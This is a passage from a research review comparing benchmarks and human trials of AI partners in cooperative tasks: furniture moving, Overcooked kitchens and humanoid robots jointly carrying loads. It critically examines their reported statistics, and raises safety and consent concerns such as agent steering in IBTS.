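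In the task with a high destination, the transport rate was slightly lower with the vision-language helper (0.26) than with no helper (0.28). With only 12 test episodes and standard errors of about 0.05, that difference is too small to be meaningful on its own. But the researchers also saw that the helper often failed to work out what the person wanted, so it kept following them and sometimes blocked their way, which could hinder the task.

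CHAIC also reports efficiency improvement, which is the change in the transport rate divided by the larger of the rates with and without the helper. This measure can mislead because any delivery gives the maximum score of 1 if the person delivers nothing without the helper. In the obstacle task, the language-model helper therefore scored 0.89 and the informed helper 0.87, although the informed helper's team delivered far more.

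### Newer models and wheelchair routes

Du and colleagues ran their main tests in May and June 2024, so their results are weak evidence of what current models can do. In *CapNav*, Su, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 13 newer models on a related problem in November 2025. Each model received a video tour of a building and a description of a traveller, such as a wheelchair user who can't use stairs. It had to decide whether a route existed for that traveller and, if so, describe it.

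GPT-5-pro scored 82.9 out of 100 for an unrestricted adult and 64.8 for a wheelchair user. Part of this drop comes from the test itself, because every trip is possible for the unrestricted adult but only 48 per cent are for the wheelchair user. A model that always answers yes would therefore always be right about the adult. All the models recognised stairs and door sills much better than narrow gaps or places with too little room to turn.

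This test gives the model the limits and has no live partner, so it is easier than CHAIC in both respects. Yet the models often failed to apply the limits they were given. Longer reasoning raised their scores by about 7 points on average but increased the mean response time from 15 to 124 seconds, which may be acceptable for planning a route but not for moving furniture with someone.

### Moving objects that have weight and shape

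In *Moving Out*, the furniture-moving benchmark of Kang and colleagues, more of the difficulty comes from the objects. Two players drag objects across a flat room to a goal area while a physics engine calculates the motion. One player can move a small object, a medium object moves faster with two, and a large object needs both. Heavier objects move more slowly, walls cause friction, and star-shaped objects catch on corners in ways that circular ones don't.

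The 12 maps call for three kinds of cooperation. Four have small objects and narrow passages, so players must hand things over or step aside. Another four require players to decide when to help each other and when to work separately. In the last four, players have to move large objects together, in one case turning a single object through a series of gaps.

One of the benchmark's two challenges is to work with new people. Kang and colleagues recorded more than 1,000 games by 36 students, who played in pairs on maps with fixed objects. To make the test repeatable, they divided the players into two groups, trained an agent on each group's games and paired the two agents. Each agent therefore played with an imitation of people whose games it had never seen.

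The other challenge is to handle new objects. Four experienced players recorded 720 games, 60 on each map, using objects of varied mass, size and shape. The test uses combinations that the recordings don't contain. For example, an agent might have to move a large star after training only with small stars and large squares.

The main score is the completion rate, in which a small object counts as 1 and a medium or large one as 2. A team that delivers two small objects but leaves a large one behind scores 0.5.

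### How BASS chooses an action

Kang and colleagues also built an agent called BASS, short for Behavior Augmentation, Simulation, and Selection. It starts from a diffusion policy, a network that learns from recorded games and generates actions by gradually refining random noise. BASS adds three steps:

1. **It creates new training games by swapping partners.** Suppose that in two recordings the red player walks from the door to the sofa, while the blue player approaches from the left in one and from the right in the other. If red's start and end positions match, the method exchanges blue's movements. The agent can then learn that the same action by red suits either approach. More than 99 per cent of the new sequences were physically possible.
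2. **It predicts what will happen next.** A network compresses the state of the room into 32 numbers, $z_t$, and combines them with both players' actions to predict $z_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t^R, a_t^H)$. Another network turns the result back into positions.
3. **It compares possible actions.** BASS pairs each of its four candidate actions with one of four predicted for its partner. It chooses the action whose predicted result leaves the objects closest to the goal, measuring distance around the walls.

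Requiring only one end of a segment to match, instead of both, made the training games more varied, but completion fell from 0.403 with the full method to 0.368. Without any swapping, it was 0.383. This agrees with the finding in the previous section that more variety doesn't necessarily produce a better partner.

BASS takes 69 milliseconds to choose an action, within the 100-millisecond limit. Testing all 16 combinations of the two players' candidate actions raised completion only from 0.503 to 0.516 and took 210 milliseconds.

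The predictions are useful but far from perfect. BASS chose the same action as it would have with the real physics engine 62.5 per cent of the time with familiar objects and 48.7 per cent of the time with varied ones, compared with 25 per cent for a random choice among four actions. Much of the benefit comes from anticipating the partner. When the researchers replaced the predicted partner actions with random ones, completion on the familiar maps fell from 0.503 to 0.397.

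### Results with simulated partners and with people

The researchers compared BASS with the diffusion policy alone. In the final test, 32 people played with both agents and had 50 seconds for each map.

| Partner | Diffusion policy | BASS |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained on the same players | 0.323 | 0.350 |
| Agent trained on different players | 0.256 | 0.301 |
| People | 0.386 | 0.651 |

The difference between the two methods with unseen simulated partners is less than twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance, but with people it is about three times its standard error. The participants also rated BASS as significantly more helpful. In another simulated test, with new objects, BASS completed 43.5% of the task and the diffusion policy completed 31.3%.

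BASS also did better than CoMeDi, one of the population methods from the previous section. On two maps with unseen partners, BASS scored 0.708 and 0.386, while CoMeDi scored 0.377 and 0.257. Kang and colleagues suggest that CoMeDi's simulated partners choose different routes but move along them in much the same way. BASS also learned from recordings of people, so its advantage could come from the method, the data, or both.

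Both agents scored higher with people, who were supposed to be the harder test. Completion is a team score, so a more adaptable partner can raise it. When two imitations play together, either can get stuck, and neither is good at rescuing the other. A person can let go of an object, try another route or go over to where the agent is waiting. Each person also played every map twice with each agent, which gave them time to learn its habits, as people did with the self-play agents in Overcooked.

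The amount of training data may be another reason. In the test with unseen simulated partners, each agent learned from only one group of players. Elsewhere in the paper, the diffusion policy scored 0.383 and BASS scored 0.503 when paired with copies of themselves, probably because they had learned from all the recordings. If the agents in the human trial also learned from all of them, a human partner made almost no difference to the diffusion policy's score and raised BASS's by about 0.15. On this reading, people could make up for BASS's weaknesses but not for the diffusion policy's.

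BASS still made many mistakes. Kang and colleagues counted three common failures.

| Failure | Diffusion policy | BASS |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't let go of an object during a handover | 79.7% | 34.3% |
| Doesn't come when the partner needs help | 68.8% | 56.3% |
| Can't grasp a large object after reaching it | 90.6% | 48.4% |

All six figures are whole numbers out of 64, which is consistent with 32 people playing two rounds with each agent. They probably show how many rounds included each failure, rather than the failure rate per attempt. BASS improved least at noticing that someone needed help, which is the ability that matters most for a partner with physical limits.

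The trial did not include pairs of people for comparison, but in the recordings two people took about 30 seconds on average to move everything. A team that has delivered only 65 per cent after 50 seconds is therefore well short of what two people can do.

### A partner's limits and an object's physics

In the CHAIC benchmark, people have different bodies, but lifting is a single action that succeeds or fails, so partners never have to adjust their forces to each other. In *Moving Out*, partners have to adjust their forces continuously, but both have the same strength and neither gets tired. BASS's results therefore don't show that it could adapt to a weaker person. CHAIC's simulated people follow fixed rules, so its results don't show how real people with the same limits would respond to a helper.

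*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* measures more directly whether a program can infer a partner's limits. Its method considers many possible lists of what a partner can do, simulates how a team with each list would play, and keeps the lists whose simulated games resemble the observed game. In a version of Overcooked with ten yes-or-no capabilities, the method misjudged 18 to 20 per cent of them after five games with simulated partners.

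The method did much worse with people. Fifteen participants played 225 games in which the rules barred them from certain actions, such as handling plates. Depending on the restrictions, the method misjudged between 46 and 75 per cent of the capabilities, while random guessing would misjudge 50 per cent on average. People often played in ways that the simulation hadn't predicted. Comparing each game with up to 50 simulated ways of playing reduced the error to between 27 and 39 per cent.

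For two of the three sets of restrictions, the improved method did only slightly better than assuming that everyone can do everything. Each of these sets removed three capabilities out of ten, so that assumption would give an error of 30 per cent. The improved method's errors were 29 and 27 per cent.

*Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines hidden limits with continuous physics, but only for simulated robots. A helper watches two robots carry an object together, one of which has an unknown fault, such as a slow joint. The helper then replaces the healthy robot on a new task with obstacles. Because the healthy robot often compensates for the fault and can hide it, the method looks for signs of the fault in both robots' movements. With two arms on fixed bases, this roughly halved the error compared with watching only the faulty robot.

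The inferred limits were nearly as useful as the true ones. With arms on mobile bases, the helper succeeded in 63 per cent of trials, compared with 70 per cent when it knew the true limits and 26 per cent when it ignored them. These percentages are consistent with 27 trials per condition, in which case the gap between 63 and 70 per cent would be two trials. However, the simulated robots chose their actions using the same model that the method used to interpret them. People don't follow such a model, and the Overcooked results suggest that accuracy could fall sharply with them.

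Researchers could add the tiring partner suggested in the previous section to *Moving Out*, then check whether an agent notices the change and takes more of the load.

### Success without a measure of safety

Neither CHAIC nor *Moving Out* measures whether the help is physically safe. With the illustrative constants above, CHAIC's frail adult would have a 50 per cent chance of lifting the 200-unit sofa at least once in ten attempts. A real person might hurt their back on the first attempt, but the simulated one can keep trying without injury. Letting this happen lowers the helper's score only through the time wasted.

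CHAIC's closest measure to safety is the share of time that the child spends away from the adult in the shopping task. It was 38 per cent with the language-model helper, 32 per cent with the random helper and 17 per cent with the informed one. The language-model helper was among the best at shopping but slightly worse than the random helper at keeping the child close. Some tasks include fragile vases on high shelves, but the published scores don't count breakages.

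*Moving Out* measures how well the players' forces agree, but not how strong they are. For forces $\vec f_1$ and $\vec f_2$, and a unit vector $\vec d$ along the line between the players, the score at each step is

$$\frac{\left|(\vec f_1 + \vec f_2)\cdot \vec d\,\right|}{\lVert \vec f_1\rVert + \lVert \vec f_2\rVert}$$

The score stays the same if both players pull ten times as hard. The other scores measure completion, remaining distance and waiting time, but not collisions, although participants complained that the simpler agent caused many by not letting go of objects.

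BASS has the same gap in how it chooses actions. It favors actions that bring the objects closest to the goal, even if the other player is in the way. The physics engine already computes collisions, so recording the hardest contact in each game would be simple.

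## Trials with people in games and traffic simulations

An AI partner that does well with simulated players may still fail with people, who change their minds, learn the partner's habits and get annoyed. Since 2025, several research groups have therefore tested new AI partners with people in on-screen tasks, mostly versions of the cooking game Overcooked. Five of these trials report enough detail to compare.

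| AI partner | Participants | What each person played | Rival agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CECP | 73 | One game of 200 steps with each agent | 5 |
| TALENTS | 119 | One four-minute game with each agent | 2 |
| PASD | 25, of whom 19 finished | One 20-minute session with each agent | 1 |
| SBC | 40 | Five one-minute games with each agent | 6 |
| IBTS | 30 | Three games of 400 steps with each agent | 2 |

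In every trial, the researchers' own agent performed best. They also trained the agents it was compared with, and no trial compared any two of the five winning agents. The results are therefore better evidence of which ideas help than of which agent is best.

### New people in new kitchens

Almost all research with Overcooked trains and tests an agent in the same kitchen, but a household robot would meet new people in homes it has never seen. CECP, short for Cross-Environment Co-Play, is the method behind the earlier finding that the agent that did best with people had trained with the least varied partners. Zhang and colleagues designed it to vary the partner and the kitchen together:

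1. Six agents train separately in self-play across randomly generated kitchens, which differ in where the onions, pots and serving counters are. As in FCP, less trained copies of each agent also join the population.
2. A new agent trains with these frozen partners, again in generated kitchens.
3. During this training, the new agent also learns to predict the next state of the game.

For a kitchen $m$ and a partner $\pi_p$, the agent maximises

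$$\mathbb{E}_{m,\,\pi_p}\left[J(\pi, \pi_p; m)\right] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(s_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)\right]$$

The first term is the usual expected return. The second penalizes poor predictions. Here $z_t$ is the network's summary of the game so far, and $a_t$ is the agent's own action. The next state also depends on the partner's action, which the network doesn't receive, so the network can predict well only if $z_t$ contains information about what the partner is about to do.

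In simulation, CECP had never seen the five standard kitchens, but it scored higher in them on average than rivals that had trained there. In another 100 new kitchens, the agents trained in a single kitchen failed. A simpler foraging game shows why partners matter too. Two players had to meet at one of two goals. An agent called CEC, which trains in many environments but only with copies of itself, coped with new goal positions. When its partner was also new, it scored about half as much as CECP.

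Zhang and colleagues recruited 73 participants aged 19 to 72 through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Each person played with all six agents in random order, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. CECP scored significantly higher than every other agent. Participants also rated it as better at adapting to them, less frustrating, and less apt to get in their way.

CECP's lead over CEC must come from the varied partners, the prediction task or both, but the trial can't separate their effects. Removing the prediction task lowered scores with simulated partners, but nobody has tested that version with people.

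A simple classifier could predict from $z_t$ whether a simulated partner was at an early, middle or late stage of training, and it became more accurate as the game went on. With people, its predictions loosely matched how much Overcooked experience they reported. The agent's behaviour also depended on its partner's skill. In one situation, the agent holds an onion, the upper pot needs one more and the nearer pot needs two. The agent tends to use the nearer pot if its partner is well trained, leaving the partner to add the last onion, but tends to walk to the upper pot if its partner is weak, so that at least one soup starts cooking.

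This adaptation to skill is useful, but it could go wrong when a player has a physical limitation. If tired arms make someone play slowly, their play may resemble a half-trained agent's, and the AI partner may start doing everything itself. CECP also predicted movements better for people who scored higher, so its predictions were worst for the people who most needed help. This may be because skilled players are easier to predict, or because games go better when the predictions are right.

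### Following a change of strategy

People also switch strategy in the middle of a game. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes TALENTS, an agent that keeps revising its estimate of what its partner is doing. Like GAMMA, it learns to compress play into a short code, using eight numbers for 50 steps. A clustering algorithm sorts the codes into groups that represent different strategies. The agent then practises with generated partners from each group and learns which actions to favour with them.

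During a game, each group $c$ serves as a forecaster. It gives the partner's actual next action some probability $p_c$, and the agent updates the group's weight $w_c$ in two steps:

$$\tilde w_c \propto w_c\, p_c^{\,\eta}, \qquad w_c^{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\tilde w_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

The first step raises the weight of groups that predicted well. The second step takes a share $\alpha$ of the total weight and divides it equally among all $K$ groups. The agent then plays its learned response to the group with the largest weight. The researchers set $\eta$ to 0.2 and $\alpha$ to 0.4.

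Suppose there are two groups, and the right one gives each of the partner's actions a probability of 0.8 while the wrong one gives it 0.4. Without the second step, 100 steps of play would favour the right group by about a million to one. If the partner then changed strategy, the agent would need another 100 steps of play to bring the groups level. With the second step, the leading group's weight settles at 55 per cent, and the other group overtakes it two moves after the change. The drawback is that two odd moves in a row can also make the agent switch. The lifting example in the second section involved the same trade-off.

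The researchers tested a change of strategy by replacing a simulated partner halfway through the game. A version of TALENTS without the second step kept responding to the old partner and earned less in the second half. The researchers didn't run this test with people, so the trial doesn't show how well the agent follows a person who changes strategy.

The 119 participants played in a harder kitchen with two recipes and orders that expired. Each person played one layout with TALENTS, GAMMA and an agent trained in the ordinary way with a partner population. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than those with either of the other agents. Participants also rated TALENTS higher than the ordinary agent for fluency and trust, but the paper reports no such difference between TALENTS and GAMMA. The researchers excluded inactive players and people who failed attention checks. The degrees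 of freedom in the published tests imply that about 86 people remained in the analysis of scores and 64 in the analysis of ratings.

*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trial and statistics as the longer paper, so the two count as one piece of evidence about people. Its simulated scores come from different training populations, so they can't be pooled with the longer paper's.

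In one simulated kitchen, TALENTS scored 866 with strategies divided into 11 groups and 651 with a single group, which leaves nothing to infer. It scored only 620 with four groups and 649 with 16, so the benefit of inferring the strategy depends on dividing the strategies well. E3T, a simpler method that trains an agent with a partly random copy of itself, averaged 549 across the layouts, compared with 606 for TALENTS. That gap is about one and a half times its standard error, and the trial with people did not include E3T.

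TALENTS did worse than the ordinary agent with simulated partners in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can make soup alone. With three training populations, it scored 34, 37 and 57, while the ordinary agent scored 56, 50 and 79. The researchers think that many of the generated partners were so unhelpful that the team earned almost no reward, which left TALENTS little to learn from.

#### Choosing between a few skills

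*Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) describes PASD, an agent with an upper policy that picks one of five or six skills and a lower policy that carries it out step by step. Such an agent tends to use one skill for everything if it is trained only to maximise the score. PASD therefore gets a bonus when play under one skill looks similar across different partners and unlike play under the other skills. The bonus makes up most of the reward early in training and shrinks to a small part later.

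The researchers recruited 25 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, another marketplace for paid online work, and compared PASD with an earlier two-level agent, HiPT.

| Kitchen | With HiPT | With PASD |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 80.0 | 118.2 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 136.4 | 198.2 |
| Coordination Ring | 46.0 | 60.0 |
| Counter Circuit | 40.0 | 62.5 |
| Forced Coordination | 20.0 | 35.0 |

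PASD did better in every kitchen. Ahmad and colleagues give the improvement as 22 to 47 per cent, but their own table implies 30 to 75 per cent, and they report no significance tests for these scores. Each soup earns 20 points, so several of the averages could not come from 19 people who each played one game per kitchen. Three of these averages would fit 11 games, so the number of games probably varied between kitchens. In Forced Coordination, a score of 20 means that the team delivered only one soup.

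### Partners that avoid part of the kitchen

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, a different team from the one behind *Moving Out*, create variety by making parts of the game unattractive to the training partner. Their method is State-Blocked Coordination, or SBC. It picks a state $\tilde s$ from earlier play and subtracts a penalty that grows as the game gets closer to that state:

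$$\tilde R = R - \alpha\, \frac{1}{\lVert s_{t+1} - \tilde s \rVert + \epsilon}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If the blocked state has a cook standing in the lower corridor, the partner learns to go round the other way and still make soup. Changing the blocked state gives the partner a different habit, so the researchers don't have to train a separate population. The agent plays the normal game, half the time with copies of itself and half with these partners, and isn't told which state is blocked.

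A partner that avoids essential states, such as picking up a plate, is useless. The method therefore estimates $\Delta V$, the value the team loses when a state is blocked, and picks states to block with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta \Delta V}$. During training, $\beta$ rises from 0 to 1. At first the method picks all states equally often. By the end, it picks a state with $\Delta V = 2$ about one-seventh as often as one with $\Delta V = 0$.

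In a small test, four agents start in the middle of a grid and have to reach four different destinations, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. Self-play agents scored 990 with their own copies but 77 with agents from other training runs, because each group had settled on its own way of dividing the destinations. SBC largely avoided this problem, scoring 982 with copies and 957 with agents from other runs. The next best method scored 236 with agents from other runs.

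In the trial with people, each of the 40 participants played 35 one-minute games, covering seven agents and the five standard kitchens. The researchers hid which agent was which and balanced the order. SBC had the highest score in all five kitchens. Participants also rated it highest on the statement "The AI partner and I coordinated well as a team".

The trial is unusual in counting collisions, defined as blocked attempts to move, per delivered soup. SBC had the fewest. This measure falls when an agent delivers more soups, even if it bumps into people just as often. With six collisions, for example, it drops from 3.0 to 2.0 if the agent delivers three soups instead of two. In two of the five kitchens, the cooks stand in separate rooms and can't collide, so an average over all five understates how often cooks collided in the other three. Collisions per minute in each shared kitchen would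 be more informative for anyone designing a robot.

The researchers' counts of individual actions make SBC's advantage look smaller than their description suggests.

| Average per game | Self-play | FCP | MEP | E3T | GAMMA | SBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Passing an item | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Receiving an item | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

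The numbers of passes and receipts don't match, so the counts presumably cover only the AI's actions. SBC received items most often, which suggests that it responded when people handed things over. But it passed items no more often than FCP or GAMMA, and E3T made nearly as many deliveries as SBC.

Some of the competing methods may also have been poorly trained. In Asymmetric Advantages, plain self-play scored 499 with unfamiliar simulated partners, while GAMMA scored 240 and MEP 64. MEP scored 40 even with its own copies, so unfamiliar partners can't explain its low score. Kang and colleagues also tuned SBC's main settings separately for each kitchen. The size of SBC's lead over other methods is therefore less certain, but the finding that blocked states produce useful partners seems sound, since removing those partners cut the simulated score in Counter Circuit from 168 to 38.

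### Steering people towards a better plan

The agents described so far adapt to whatever the person does. *Beyond Partner Diversity* argues that an agent that tolerates every habit may never help the team find a better one. Its method, Influence-Based Team Steering (IBTS), first trains five simulated teams, whose members earn extra reward for actions that make a teammate more likely to make an important move within four steps. A second network then learns to identify which of the five teams the current play most resembles, based on the last 20 steps.

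Let $p_t(m)$ be the probability that the current play belongs to team $m$, and $S(m)$ that team's score on a scale from 0 to 1. The quality of the current play is

$$Q_t = \sum_{m} p_t(m)\, S(m)$$

During training, the agent gets a bonus whenever $Q$ is higher ten steps later. Suppose the team's play looks 70 per cent like that of a team that scores 0.4 and 30 per cent like that of a team that scores 0.9, which gives $Q = 0.55$. If the shares are 40 and 60 per cent ten steps later, $Q$ has risen to 0.70, and the agent earns a bonus proportional to the 0.15 rise. It learns to draw its partners towards the patterns of the better teams.

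Thirty people took part, 28 of them in person. Ten played alone with the AI, and the other 20 played in pairs, each pair sharing a kitchen with the AI. The game advanced only after every player had chosen an action, so the trial was not in real time. Players were also not allowed to talk.

Four of the 12 comparisons, which covered three kitchens, two team sizes and two rival methods, were significant. In a kitchen that requires a long chain of handovers, people playing alone with IBTS averaged 251, compared with 217 with MEP and 174 with GAMMA. The $p$-value for GAMMA is the smallest that the test can give with ten participants, so presumably all ten scored higher with IBTS. Pairs in Forced Coordination averaged 479 with IBTS, compared with 435 with MEP and 423 with GAMMA. Average scores with IBTS were 16 and 10 per cent higher than with MEP, the better of the two rival methods in both cases.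 The other eight comparisons don't rule out an effect of steering, because with groups of ten the test can detect only large and consistent differences.

The value of such a gain depends on how much control the person gives up for it. Human colleagues steer one another all the time, for instance by holding out a plate at the right moment, and few people would object to an AI partner doing the same. But IBTS pursues patterns that earned high scores in simulation, and the person never agreed to them. Participants answered a questionnaire about fluency, trust, satisfaction and the balance of work, but it did not cover whether they felt free to play their own way. In the groups of three, participants trusted their human teammate more than any of the AI agents.

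The researchers warn that steering could disrupt coordination between people, or favour efficient patterns that not everyone wants. The risk is greater when people carry a real load, because the best-scoring way to move a table may be a fast one that hurts a carrier's back. IBTS would treat a carrier who slows down for that reason as a member of a worse team. Steering only towards plans within the person's physical limits would prevent the worst cases. People should also be able to refuse a plan without a reason, but IBTS has no way to register a refusal.

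### Slow reasoning and fast action

Language models could in principle understand a partner without this special training, but they respond too slowly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework*, measured the effect of this delay by having each model play 20 games of a harder version of Overcooked alone. Each request asked the model for one larger action, such as preparing an ingredient.

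Models with fewer than 20 billion parameters answered quickly, but their actions earned almost nothing. Some larger models chose good actions but answered so late that they ended with negative scores, because every missed order costs points. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did worse than many smaller ones. All of them scored lower than a finite-state machine, a short hand-written program that follows rules to move between fixed situations.

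The researchers therefore built DPT-Agent around that program. The name refers to dual process theory, the idea in psychology that people have a fast, intuitive way of thinking and a slow, deliberate one. The fast part is the finite-state machine, which always has a next action ready, together with a standard route-finding algorithm that turns the action into steps. The slow part is a language model that works in the background and does three jobs:

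1. It reads the history of the game and writes a short description of the person's habits and likely plans.
2. It compares this description with the score so far and updates a list of guidelines for its own behaviour.
3. It turns the guidelines into code that changes the rules of the finite-state machine.

If the person keeps filling pots and never serves, the finite-state machine goes on preparing food while the language model detects the pattern. A few seconds later, new code arrives that gives serving a higher priority. If the model is slow, the agent adapts late but keeps working.

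DPT-Agent did better than other language-model agents with both rule-based partners and people, and people also rated it higher. It was especially useful with slow reasoning models, because their conclusions changed a program that was already running instead of producing moves that came too late. Faster models haven't removed the need for such a design. In the Realtime-Bench tests described in the first section, a much newer model still did far worse when time kept passing while it reasoned.

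The design depends heavily on situations, larger actions and default rules that somebody has to write by hand in advance. This is feasible for a kitchen with a few ingredients, but there is no comparable list for two people turning a sofa in a stairwell. Code written by a language model can also contain mistakes, so a robot running it would need a safety filter that the model can't edit.

### When interests partly conflict

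The players in these kitchens share a single score, but people in traffic have partly different aims. A pedestrian and the passengers of a driverless car approaching the same crossing all want to avoid a collision, but each side would rather go first.

Suppose a car and a pedestrian each get 10 points for going first and 4 for going second. The total is 14 whether the car always yields or never does, but the pedestrian gets 10 if the car yields and 4 if it doesn't. A team score can't show this difference, and neither can the single shared reward in the first section's formulas, so a trial in simulated traffic would have to report each side's score separately.

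### Short games and no risk of injury

Sessions in all the kitchen trials were short. Most people spent one to five minutes with each agent, and the longest unbroken session with one agent was 20 minutes. That is enough time to learn that an agent always uses the left-hand pot, but not to find out whether people come to rely on the agent too much or whether its help still suits them after an hour.

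The agents also acted at different speeds. In the harder kitchen used for TALENTS, agents can take ten actions a second and people only three or four, so the researchers slowed the agents down, which they note may have hurt the agents' planning. Without such a limit, an agent can raise the team's score by doing most of the work, and someone who presses keys slowly may contribute very little to a record score.

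Most participants were young, and many came from websites for paid online work. In the CECP trial, half were under 29, and the IBTS trial had nobody over 35. Researchers normally exclude people who stop playing, since some were never paying attention. But others may have quit because they found the agent unbearable to play with, and leaving them out makes the agents look better. The PASD trial excluded six of its 25 participants because they stopped playing.

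None of the players could get hurt. A collision in Overcooked only cancels a move, and both cooks can try again a fraction of a second later. An agent can therefore learn to cut in front of people whenever this saves time on average, and people can learn to push past it. Players also never have to hold up a weight while waiting for the other player to move.

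## Trials with people and physical robots

A person and a robot that hold the same load push on each other all the time, so the robot needs a rule for responding to a push. The usual rule is admittance control. The robot measures the force at its gripper and moves as an imaginary object would move under that force. The imaginary object is a mass attached to a damper and a spring:

$$M\ddot{x} + D\dot{x} + K(x - x_d) = F$$

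$F$ is the measured force, $x$ is the gripper's position and $x_d$ is its planned position. The mass $M$ determines how slowly the robot accelerates, the damping $D$ determines how hard the person has to push to keep it moving, and the stiffness $K$ determines how strongly it pulls back towards the planned position. Engineers choose all three values, so they can make a heavy robot feel light.

Yang and Mavrogiannis used a mass of 2 kilograms, damping of 25 newton-seconds per metre and no spring. Under a steady force of 10 newtons, the container speeds up until the damping cancels the push, at 10/25 = 0.4 metres per second. It reaches 63 per cent of that speed in 2/25 = 0.08 seconds, not counting the lag from the sensor's filter. With a spring of 100 newtons per metre, the same push would move the container only 10 centimetres, and it would drift back when the person let go. A spring suits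 a robot that holds a workpiece steady, but not one that has to cross a room. *Efficient and Compliant Control Framework for Versatile Human-Humanoid Collaborative Transportation* (Kumbhar, Kulkarni and Artemiadis, 2025) describes an earlier humanoid controller whose spring tied the robot to its starting point, so the person had to work hard to move it away.

### Moving before the push

A person has to drag along a robot that only yields, even if its controller has no spring. Yang and Mavrogiannis ran trials with such a controller. At the average speed in those trials, 0.445 metres per second, it takes 11 newtons to overcome the damping alone. The measured average force was 13.4 newtons.

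To reduce the force the person has to supply, the robot predicted how the load would move next and added the admittance response to the prediction. If the person wants to walk at 0.5 metres per second and the robot predicts 0.3, the person has to supply force for only the remaining 0.2. That takes 5 newtons instead of 12.5, ignoring the filter and the small forces that the controller treats as zero. The prediction came from a network trained on recordings of 31 pairs of people carrying a 27-kilogram object like a stretcher. The network used the last three seconds of motion to predict the next second.

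| Controller | Time | Average force | Interaction work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yields only | 20.1 s | 13.4 N | 115.4 J |
| Yields and follows a hand-designed planner | 18.8 s | 9.3 N | 59.2 J |
| Yields and follows the learned prediction | 17.5 s | 8.2 N | 47.1 J |

Most of the saving came from simply having the robot head for the goal, since the hand-designed planner already cut the work by almost half. The learned prediction saved another 12 joules, which is less than the standard deviation between the six participants. A drawback of both predictive controllers was that they changed the load's speed more abruptly than the yielding one. The robot had the route in advance, so the trial didn't test whether it could infer where the person wanted to go.

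Interaction work is force multiplied by movement, so holding a load at a constant height adds nothing to the total, even though it tires the arms. This mattered little with a 3.75-kilogram container, but with a heavy table the measure would leave out much of the person's effort.

### Humanoids that share a load

A robot on wheels can simply roll when someone pulls it. A humanoid also has to step, or it will fall over. Kumbhar and colleagues plan the steps of a humanoid called Digit with a simplified model, in which the robot is a point mass on a weightless leg and springs and dampers connect it to the box. The springs pull the robot towards the box instead of its starting point, so it can follow the person anywhere. The planner assumes that the box will keep its recent average speed:

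$$v_{\text{new}} = \alpha\, v_{\text{old}} + (1-\alpha)\, v_{\text{measured}}$$

Averaging steadies the footsteps but delays the response. If $\alpha$ were 0.9 and the box stopped suddenly, the estimate would still be 35 per cent of the old speed after ten updates. The hands can yield while the estimate catches up. Kumbhar and colleagues found that collaboration was most efficient when the footsteps were fairly stiff and the hands soft. Their box weighed 15 kilograms, a load two people would often share.

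#### COLA and its three training stages

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *COLA*, a different team from the one behind CHAIC, trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to carry objects with a person without cameras or force sensors. The robot senses only its own joints and the orientation of its body. Training took 48 hours on one graphics card and had three stages:

1. **A body controller.** In simulation, the robot learns to walk at a commanded speed, raise and lower itself, and hold its hands in a commanded position while forces act on them.
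2. **A teacher.** The simulator places an object in the robot's hands, with a simulated carrier at the other end. A second network receives the object's exact position and speed and adds corrections to the first network's output. It earns reward for matching the carrier's speed, keeping the object level and keeping the horizontal force small.
3. **A student.** A third network learns by behaviour cloning to reproduce the combined output without any information about the object. It has only the last 25 time steps of the robot's own movements and commands, and this is the network that runs on the real robot.

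The student can manage without a force sensor because a pull on the hand shows up in the joints. Each motor drives its joint towards a target angle, much as a spring would. When the joint is still, the torque is

$$\tau = K_p\,(q_{\text{target}} - q)$$

Suppose the stiffness $K_p$ is 100 newton-metres per radian, and a pull leaves the elbow 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees, short of its target. The torque is then 5 newton-metres, which corresponds to a pull of 20 newtons on a hand 25 centimetres from the elbow. COLA's network learns which movement to make for each pattern of joint errors, without calculating this force. A heavier object also causes joint errors, so the network has to learn to distinguish extra weight from a pull.

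#### How much effort COLA saves

Du and colleagues give two figures for the reduction in human effort, 24.7 per cent in the abstract and 31.47 per cent in the introduction. They measured effort in simulation, as the average horizontal force between the carrier and the object. The leader version of COLA receives a target speed, while the follower version receives no command and has to infer everything.

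| Design | Average horizontal force |
|---|---|
| Network that predicts explicit movement commands | 19.1 N |
| Transformer as the student network | 19.4 N |
| COLA, follower | 14.6 N |
| COLA, leader | 12.3 N |

The follower's reduction is 24 or 25 per cent, depending on the comparison, which supports the abstract's figure. The leader's is about 36 per cent, so neither version achieves a 31.47 per cent reduction against these two designs. The leader also has an advantage in this test because the simulator picks the carrier's speed from a range that ends at the robot's target speed, so the target contains information about what the carrier will do.

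The force fell by a quarter, or about 5 newtons, which is roughly the weight of half a litre of water. The measure covers only horizontal force, so it can't show how much of the object's weight the robot supports.

The simulated carrier is a solid body that the simulator drives at a chosen speed and towards a chosen height. Unlike a person, it has no strength limit, never tires and never lets go. If the robot lags, the carrier keeps pulling, whereas a person might slow down or drop the load. Low forces in this simulation show that the robot follows well, but it never practised with a struggling partner.

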